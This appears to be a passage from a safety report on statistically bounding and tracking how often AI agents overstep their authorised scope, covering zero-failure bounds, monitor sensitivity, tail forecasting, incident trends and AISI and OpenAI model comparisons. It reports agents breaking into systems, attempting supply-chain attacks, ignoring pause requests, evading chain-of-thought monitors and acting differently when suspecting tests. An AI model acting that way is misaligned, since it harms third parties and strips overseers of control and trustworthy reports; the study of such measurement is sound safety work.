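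METR's findings suggest that sharing results helped the agents more than extra attempts alone would have. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and the results stayed on the board for others to use, whereas a single agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its run, even if it has a larger budget.

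Sharing also caused problems for the agents, which interfered with each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. METR says it is hard to determine how much the coordination helped or distracted them, and the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer by 13 July. Messages could also make agents more likely to stop, for example by convincing them that a task is impossible or that a plan is wrong. Sharing may therefore change the chances of completing, stopping and overstepping at once, and no single larger value of K would represent that.

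Bouke proposes comparing agents that can share with agents that can't, giving both groups the same total number of attempts. If the connected group oversteps more often, sharing has added risk beyond what comes from making more attempts. The July records can't replace this experiment because agents that never found the board tended to have easier tasks or less time. They would probably have overstepped less often even if no agent could have communicated.

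## What a record of few or no failures can show

An operator has to estimate the risk per run from test runs, in which the event may never have happened. A clean record puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit depends on how many runs there were, how reliably someone would have noticed an event, and how closely the runs were related.

### The rule of three

As before, if p is the chance of an event in one run, n independent runs all pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, analysts rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies:

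(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per run when a test produces no failures. After 1,000 such runs, the bound is about 0.3%, or three in 1,000. A similar calculation gives a bound when the test produces a few failures.

| Events in 1,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
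|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.70% |

With few events, the true rate could be several times the observed one. Observing one event instead of none raises the upper bound on the true rate only from 0.30% to 0.47%.

In AISI's July test, five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. The upper bound on their combined rate is 6.6%, more than twice the 2.9% that AISI observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the five models had shared that 2.9% rate, there would still have been a 28% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

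### Two forecasts from the same clean record

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs without an event and the operator plans 1,000 more. If p is at its upper bound of 0.3%, the chance of at least one event in the new runs is 95%, because the bound is defined as the rate at which 1,000 runs have only a 5% chance of passing without an event.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1). The chance that m further runs are also clean, given n clean ones, is:

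(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n and m both equal to 1,000, this is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one event is almost exactly 50%.

The analysts agree on the bound, since the uniform prior also gives a 95% chance that p is below about 0.3%. The 95% forecast assumes the worst rate that the test did not rule out. The 50% forecast averages over all possible rates, and after 1,000 clean runs most of the weight is on rates well below 0.3%. An operator who wants to know how bad things could be without relying on prior beliefs should use the 95% figure as a stress test, not as an estimate of what will happen. The 50% figure is an estimate only for someone who accepts the prior.

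The uniform prior is hard to accept for an agent that its developer has trained to stay within limits. Before any testing, it implies a 50% chance of an event in the first run and a 99% chance that p is above 1%. Another analyst might think there is an even chance that the agent can't overstep on these tasks, and otherwise treat all values of p as equally likely. After 1,000 clean runs, this analyst would put the chance of an event in the next 1,000 at about 0.05%, a thousandth of the uniform-prior figure. The two estimates differ only because the analysts started with different priors.

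### How much testing a strict target needs

Suppose a developer expects a million runs and wants the chance of any event among them to be at most 1%. The probability of an event per run, p, must then be no higher than about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million independent runs with no events.

The number of test runs needed is a fixed multiple of the number of deployment runs. The multiple depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

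| Accepted chance of any event in deployment | Clean test runs per deployment run, using the 95% bound | Clean test runs per deployment run, with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 9 |
| 1% | 298 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 999 |

For a developer who expects a million runs and accepts a 1% risk, the uniform prior reduces the required number of test runs from 298 million to 99 million. Either test is far larger than the deployment. A single event during the test would raise the requirement under the 95% bound to about 470 million runs. If the developer then changed the agent to fix the problem, the earlier runs would be evidence about a different version.

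Agents are easier to test in bulk than most machines because a developer can run many copies at once. If each run takes an hour and costs a dollar, 300 million runs, with 10,000 running in parallel, would take about three and a half years and cost $300 million.

### The precedent of ultra-reliable software

Engineers reached the same limit decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. They also concluded that models that predict reliability from the pattern of bugs found and fixed so far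 still require far too much testing.

They allow one exception, for systems that engineers can test much faster than anyone uses them. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. The exception would cover an agent that its operator plans to use only occasionally. If the operator plans 1,000 runs and accepts a 1% risk of a failure across all of them, about 300,000 test runs without a failure are enough. The exception offers little help to a developer whose customers will run the agent a billion times.

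Targets this strict can be reasonable when exposure is large, as it is for a widely used agent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical system on a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that one system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

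Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as the system's structure and the quality of its engineering, could make up for the shortage of test data. They concluded that combining these sources raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. Three years later, Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in use.

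### Using evidence about the parts

Engineers of self-driving cars have since argued that knowing how a system is designed can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They use the term "Approval Trap" for trying to prove a finished car safe by road testing alone, which would take a large fleet many years.

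In a simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the first sensor misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. With a uniform prior, their estimated chances of missing the next pedestrian are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. A tester who ignored the car's design would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

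The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Butler and Finelli had objected to the equivalent assumption about backup software, that programs written by separate teams fail independently. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm it at very low failure rates, because the simultaneous failures it would need to observe are too rare.

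For agents, e divides naturally into the attempt disposition, a, multiplied by the boundary yield, b. Showing directly that e is below one in a million takes about three million clean attempts. Alternatively, an evaluator could observe 3,000 attempts with nothing out of scope, which bounds a at 0.1%, and 3,000 out-of-scope attempts that the barrier blocked, which bounds b at 0.1%. Multiplying these bounds e at one in a million, with about 90% confidence because either 95% bound may be wrong.

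An agent that almost never makes out-of-scope attempts is hard to get 3,000 of them from, so the evaluator would have to provoke them, for example by instructing the agent to overstep. The barrier might block nearly all of these but still fail against attempts the agent makes on its own, which could be rarer and better aimed. A bound on b from provoked attempts therefore applies to unprovoked ones only if the two kinds are about equally hard to block.

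### Events that nobody detects

The rule of three assumes that someone would have noticed any event. If a monitor catches only a fraction of real events, called its sensitivity, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p × sensitivity)^n, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

If 1,000 runs produce no alerts, the upper bound on the event rate is 0.6% for a monitor that catches half of all events and 3% for one that catches a tenth. If the share of events the monitor catches is unknown, the runs don't establish a bound.

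An evaluator can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by planting known cases. If the evaluator plants 50 cases and the monitor catches all of them, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 94%. This bound applies only to events like the planted ones. Sensitivity may be lowest for the most serious events, because an agent deliberately working against its operators has a reason to hide. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor built on the agent's own model may also miss the agent's failures.

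A clean record can also result from the choice of tests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often failures will happen in use. Testers looking for faults favour difficult or suspicious cases, so the failure rate they measure is not an estimate of the rate in use. An analyst can correct for this only by knowing how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in use.

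### Runs that share a cause

A record with no failures is weaker evidence when the runs are related. If the n runs are divided equally among C independent situations, the worst case is that all the runs in a situation have the same outcome, so each situation counts as a single trial. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3/C, and it holds however closely the runs within a situation are related. If all the runs are independent, the bound is about 3/n. For cases in between, the beta-binomial model described earlier can give a more precise figure, but it requires an assumption about how failure rates are distributed across situations.

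When Ying and colleagues restored the limits on their agents' authority, none of 250 runs lost control. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of losing control would be 1.2%. But the runs came from only ten settings. If those settings were a random sample, agents could still always overstep in up to 26% of settings of this kind. Reducing that 26% would require more settings rather than more runs in the same ten.

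### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published one of the largest clean records. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in one session) from its internal coding agents over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden plan against its operators. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system.

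OpenAI gives the total only as "tens of millions", so the table assumes 20 million. The figure of 20,000 independent situations is invented and stands for the number of distinct combinations of model, project and type of task.

| Share of highest-severity cases that the monitor catches | Upper bound if all 20 million trajectories are independent | Upper bound if only 20,000 situations are independent |
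|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 6,700 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 670 |

The same record gives bounds that differ by a factor of 10,000. Even the lowest bound doesn't rule out a highest-severity case in the near future. If OpenAI ran another 20 million independent trajectories, the chance of at least one such case would be about 50%, assuming a uniform prior and a perfect monitor.

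OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence of its sensitivity. If there were 30 such reports, the monitor's sensitivity would be above 90% for the kind of incidents that employees notice. But a scheming agent would try not to be noticed, so these reports provide little evidence of the sensitivity needed for the table.

The count of 1,000 moderate alerts has a statistical margin of only about 6% either way. The larger problem is that many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the rate in ordinary work must be lower than the overall rate of one alert per 20,000 trajectories (1,000 in 20 million). Calculating the ordinary rate would require removing those tests from both the alerts and the trajectories.

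The highest severity level also differs from the out-of-scope effects that this report counts. It describes a pattern of behaviour that suggests intent, whereas an agent can cause an out-of-scope effect by mistake. OpenAI's record therefore can't bound the rate of these effects. The record also covers only internal coding work, so it didn't show how OpenAI's agents would behave in the cybersecurity evaluation four months later, when they broke into Hugging Face.

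### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three ignores near misses. A test with no failures gives the same bound whether the agent nearly failed several times or never came close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to forecast risks at a larger scale than the test. The work, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, concerns queries to a chatbot.

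Evaluators begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. A query that gets a safe answer the first time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. They can estimate this probability by sending the query many times. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate it directly from the model without sampling.

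The queries can be ranked by elicitation probability, which is the chance that a query produces the behavior being tested for. One query in n has an elicitation probability above the tail quantile Q(n). In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is roughly Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is roughly Q(100). A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one with a probability near Q(100,000), which is far higher than any in the test.

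To estimate that value, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Here p is the elicitation probability of one query. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest score follows the Gumbel type. If so, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score gives nearly a straight line for high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

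In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

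Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.29. The elicitation probability rises tenfold at first, then more slowly because it can't exceed 100%.

The last step is to calculate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one unwanted output when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the elementary formula with a different chance for each query. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by randomly drawing each query's elicitation probability, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for extreme ones. As with repeated runs, the total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

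### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to predict how likely Claude models were to reveal dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which extrapolates from all the test queries rather than only the highest-scoring ones.

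| | Gumbel method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the highest elicitation probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but an operator can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

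For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. An unbiased method would forecast too low about half the time. The Gumbel method did so 34% of the time in these tests, so it leaned towards caution.

The test closest to loss of control used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights or other important information outside. One asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and measured how each one changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chance of choosing the misaligned answer. The Gumbel method's forecasts of the highest chance were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. The Gumbel method's error rose to 14 points in the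 cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the Gumbel method was no better overall than the log-normal model.

Choosing an answer is very different from taking an action. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were synthetic and that the model might behave differently with open-ended prompts. The model is also about two years old, and the experiment involved no tools or repeated attempts.

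### Rare kinds of input

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues point out that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt to the model. Even if the assumption holds, the forecast can fail when some kinds of query are too rare to appear in the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Of the prompts meant to extract it, 0.32% are of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The ten highest scores in the test therefore usually come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them can't predict the effect of the rare, more effective ones.

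The forecast error has three main sources. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test omits a dangerous kind of input, the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, had tended to overestimate, possibly because their queries for each substance came from a single template and so were probably more alike than real ones. An operator's users write prompts more like WildChat's, which suggests that the 34% rate of underestimates is too optimistic for ordinary deployment.

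Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalised the model for errors in forecasting the deployment from the test. They also blocked changes that would have improved the forecast by making the model riskier. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simple simulation where an agent must avoid traps. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the result with measures not used in training.

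### Measuring very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues' method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating those by repetition takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of the requests that could eventually produce a harmful answer.

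Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each of those has a weight of 0.001, the original model's chance of a harmful answer is 0.02%. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

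*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Developers who can only query a model need a different method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces one that estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to severe behaviour.

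To apply the forecast to agents, an evaluator would replace the query with a task and the elicitation probability with F(K), the chance of an out-of-scope effect in one run of that task. Running 1,000 tasks 500 times each takes half a million runs, but 500 runs are too few to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from zero on any single task. The method also needs ten tasks with a measurable risk to fit a line. Importance sampling becomes less stable over long runs because the weight is a product over every piece of text the agent produces, so small differences multiply.

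An evaluator could instead score each task by how often the agent makes a blocked out-of-scope attempt, which is usually more common than an effect. The evaluator would then be forecasting attempts, and would still need the boundary yield to forecast loss-of-control events.

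## How to tell whether the risk is rising or falling

A test result describes one version of an agent at one time. Operators and governments also want to know whether the risk is changing. They use "trend" for at least four quantities, which can move in opposite directions: the number of incidents, the incident rate per run, the incident rate on a fixed set of tasks, and the total expected harm.

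In a hypothetical example, a company ran its agent a million times last year and 400,000 times this year. Over the same period, it switched to a newer version of the agent, moved most routine work to a cheaper program, and gave the agent harder jobs with access to more valuable systems.

| Measure | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an out-of-scope effect | 1,980 | 1,888 | Down 5% |
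| Share of all runs | 0.20% | 0.47% | More than doubled |
| Share of runs at last year's mix of tasks | 0.20% | 0.16% | Down 20% |
| Expected harm | $198,000 | $944,000 | Nearly five times as much |

The count is the number of events the company's staff had to deal with. The share of all runs predicts how many events to expect in the next thousand runs, as long as the work stays the same. The share at last year's mix shows that the new version behaves better than the old one on the same work. The harm figures are based on an assumed average cost per event of $100 last year and $500 this year. The first and third rows fell and the other two rose, so someone could report either a fall or a rise by choosing which rows to quote.

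### Counting public reports

The best-known count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from AISI. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year up to late August. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned web summary from 0dev, gives 306 for July, a rise of 93.67%, which implies 158 for June. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, repeats the Observatory's July figure, so it is not independent evidence.

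If the reports were independent, a rise from 158 to 306 would be far too large to be chance. The harder question is what rose. The Observatory relies on people describing incidents on the social network X, and Eastern Eye notes that most of this year's cases came from software developers. Someone has to notice the incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. The count is therefore a product of three things:

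reports = runs × rate per run × share of incidents that someone posts

We know only the product of agent use, the rate of incidents per run and the share of incidents posted. If use grew by 20% between June and July and the share posted grew by 30%, the rate per run rose by about 24%. If both grew by 50%, the rate per run fell by about 14%. These growth figures are hypothetical, but people did have reasons to post more in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents that month, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. Developers who have just read about such cases are more likely to recognise one.

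The Observatory says its figures probably understate the problem. If people posted the same share of incidents every month, say one in 50, the total would be far too low but the near-doubling would be real. The trend is unreliable because that share can change and nobody measures it.

The Observatory's count also differs from a count of out-of-scope effects because it includes cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. A lie to the user can therefore qualify even if it has no effect outside the agent's limits, while accidentally deleting a database may not. The cases vary widely in severity. In one, an agent working for a gym member in Australia removed another person from a class waiting list to give its user the place. It later apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position.

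The count is better evidence that such behaviour happens at all in ordinary use. The Centre's Tommy Shaffer-Shane presents it that way, in reply to people who think the behaviour happens only in tests. Turning the count into a rate would require a measure of total use, which developers have for their own products. An outside body could recruit a fixed group of users, log all their agents' runs, and search the logs for incidents instead of waiting for people to post about them.

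### Reporting delay

Incidents become public some time after they happen, which makes the latest months look safer than they were. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. A chart by disclosure date puts this incident in September, regardless of when the break-in occurred. Charting incidents by the date they happened corrects the month, but that month's total was still one too low until the disclosure.

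Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. Half become public by the end of the same month, 80% by the end of the next month, and all by the end of the month after that. At the end of July, a chart of public incidents by the month they happened shows 100 for May, 80 for June and 50 for July. The risk appears to have halved in two months, although incidents are still happening at the same rate.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease. They correct for it by dividing each month's count by the share of cases they expect to have been reported so far. If that share is half for July's AI incidents, the 50 known incidents become 50/0.5, or 100. The correction works only if the reporting delay is stable. If a scandal in July led people to report faster, so that 70 of the month's 100 incidents were public by its end, the analyst would calculate 70/0.5, or 140, and wrongly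 report a 40% rise. Delays for AI agents may be especially unstable, because a single investigation of old logs can uncover months of incidents at once.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

A rate per run corrects for growth in the number of runs, but not for a change in the mix of tasks. In the opening example, the new version's rate fell by a fifth on both kinds of task, yet the overall rate more than doubled because a larger share of runs was on the riskier kind.

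| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs on impossible tasks | 2% | 10% |
| Rate on impossible tasks | 5% | 4% |
| Rate on other tasks | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Overall rate | 0.20% | 0.47% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of tasks. This year it is 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.08%, or 0.47%. With last year's mix it would have been 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.08%, or 0.16%. Statisticians call this second calculation standardisation and use it, for example, to compare death rates between a town with many retired people and one with many students.

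Standardisation also separates the effect of the change in mix from the effect of the better version. The old version would have had a rate of 0.59% on this year's mix. The change in mix therefore raised the rate by 0.39 percentage points, and the better version lowered it by 0.12.

The result can depend on which mix of tasks the analyst chooses. Suppose the new version's rate had instead risen to 6% on impossible tasks and fallen to 0.05% on others. With last year's mix, the overall rate would have fallen from 0.20% to 0.17%. With this year's mix, it would have risen from 0.59% to 0.65%. Both answers are correct, because the new version is safer for last year's work and more dangerous for this year's. An operator in this position should report the rate for each kind of task and calculate the overall rate with the mix planned for the coming year.

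The share of impossible tasks could plausibly rise, because people give harder work to agents they believe are more capable. This would matter because in six of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the agent could not have completed its task within scope. But an operator can standardise only over categories recorded in the log, and nobody labels a task "impossible" in advance. The nearest substitute is the group of never-solved tasks, which changes with each new model because better agents solve some of them.

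### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Testing two versions of an agent on the same tasks under the same conditions keeps changes in task mix, exposure and reporting from distorting the comparison. AISI did this for three OpenAI models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), using 100 scenarios written by a language model. In each scenario, the agent had already tried and failed to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another model simulated the results of every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI ran each scenario five times with a limit of 200 turns, at maximum reasoning effort in most cases, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

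The headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the challenge. Help Net Security reports 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The article describes these as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues also count runs in which the simulated maintainer refused the code. They class some earlier steps as out-of-scope effects too, so the share of runs with any such effect is at least as high as the headline figure.

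The gap of 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 runs per model, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 4.5 points. Even if all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent observations per model, the margin would be about 10 points.

The gap may still reflect differences in capability rather than in willingness to overstep. Many runs reached the 200-turn limit while the agent was stuck at an earlier step. A more capable agent gets further within that limit, so it would reach the last step more often even if it were no more inclined to begin overstepping. AISI found a similar effect in its capability tests, where raising the limit on computing power changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Comparing how often each model took the first out-of-scope step would reduce this problem.

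The same conditions can also affect the versions differently. On the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to overstep in early testing, it asked for permission in 82% of runs. It received a standard automated message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had been there to answer "no", Astra might have overstepped much less often, but Sol's rate would have been the same. The measured gap therefore applies to agents running unattended.

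The wording of the task had an even larger effect than the choice of model. On the same ten scenarios, Astra reached the most severe step in 26 of 50 runs (52%), but in only 4 of 49 (8%) after AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. That sentence reduced the rate by a factor of more than six, while the difference between Astra and Sol was a factor of less than five. A laboratory that clarified its instructions when it changed models could easily mistake the effect of the clearer instructions for progress in alignment.

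### OpenAI's comparisons of the same models

OpenAI's own comparisons of Astra and Sol show the opposite trend. OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face incident to build a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards. Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

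The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on 54,218 tasks, or rates of about 0.06% and 0.13%. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 70% of Sol's, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords, even though its total was lower. Reporting only the total would hide that increase, which could matter a good deal if stolen credentials lead to more serious failures.

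Fewer flags mean lower risk only if the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in both versions. If it were 47% as likely to catch a failure by Astra as one by Sol, the true failure rates would be equal. The monitor may catch a smaller share of Astra's failures, because OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try. Planting the same known failures in both versions' logs would help check whether the monitor's catch rate differs between them.

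AISI's test and OpenAI's tests cover different situations, so both sets of results can be correct. Astra overstepped less in OpenAI's simulated coding work and more when AISI left it alone with a cybersecurity task it couldn't solve. OpenAI built one of its tests from a failure it had already studied closely, and developers usually fix such failures before less familiar ones. AISI also worked from known incidents, but chose a different type of behaviour. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The combined evidence doesn't support a general claim that Astra is safer or more dangerous.

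### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently when it identifies a task as a test, and newer models may recognise tests more often. The measured rate on a fixed set of tasks can then change even if behaviour in real use has not.

In AISI's simulation, suspecting a test may have made behaviour worse, since an agent that believes a target is fake has less reason to leave it alone. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Astra sometimes justified its actions by saying the target was fake. Souly and colleagues found that it mentioned such considerations more often than the two older models did. They think this may explain part of the rise, but they couldn't determine how much.

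The whole gap between Sol's and Astra's rates of reaching the most severe step could come from how often each model recognized that the targets were simulated. Suppose, using invented figures, that every model reaches that step in 5% of runs when it believes the targets are real and in 60% when it believes they are simulated. A model that recognized the simulation in 2.4% of its runs would have an overall rate of 6.3%, the same as Sol. A model that recognized it in 44% would have a rate of 29.2%, the same as Astra, even though the two models would be equally dangerous in the real world.

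Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Astra often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had described as likely to be real. Some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. For example, it dismissed a file fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, but the fingerprint had 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that such claims may be excuses for the behaviour rather than its cause. They add that attacking an out-of-scope target violates the instructions whether or not the target is real.

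Varying the realism of the simulation on purpose would help show whether recognizing it affects a model's rate. If Astra's rate fell as the simulation's flaws were removed and Sol's stayed the same, recognition would be the likelier explanation. AISI made its simulation more realistic between early testing and the final results, but it has not published a comparison of this kind. Comparing only the runs in which neither model voiced suspicion would not settle the question, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down, and AISI's tools at first missed some of Astra's statements because its reasoning was written so differently from earlier models'. Those runs may also be the easier or shorter ones.

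### When each failure could do more damage

Total expected harm is the number of runs multiplied by the rate of events per run and the average harm per event. It can rise even as the rate falls if the agent is run more often or the average event does more harm. OpenAI's flags suggest that Astra oversteps 47% as often as Sol. If so, at equal use, Astra's expected harm is higher than Sol's when its average event does more than 2.1 times as much harm.

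Newer models can do more damage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on AISI's test of agents against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run.

AISI instructed the agents to attack the network, so the result is evidence of what could happen if they overstepped, but not of how often they would do so unprompted. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfiguration gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Attacks on a well-defended organisation would probably succeed less often.

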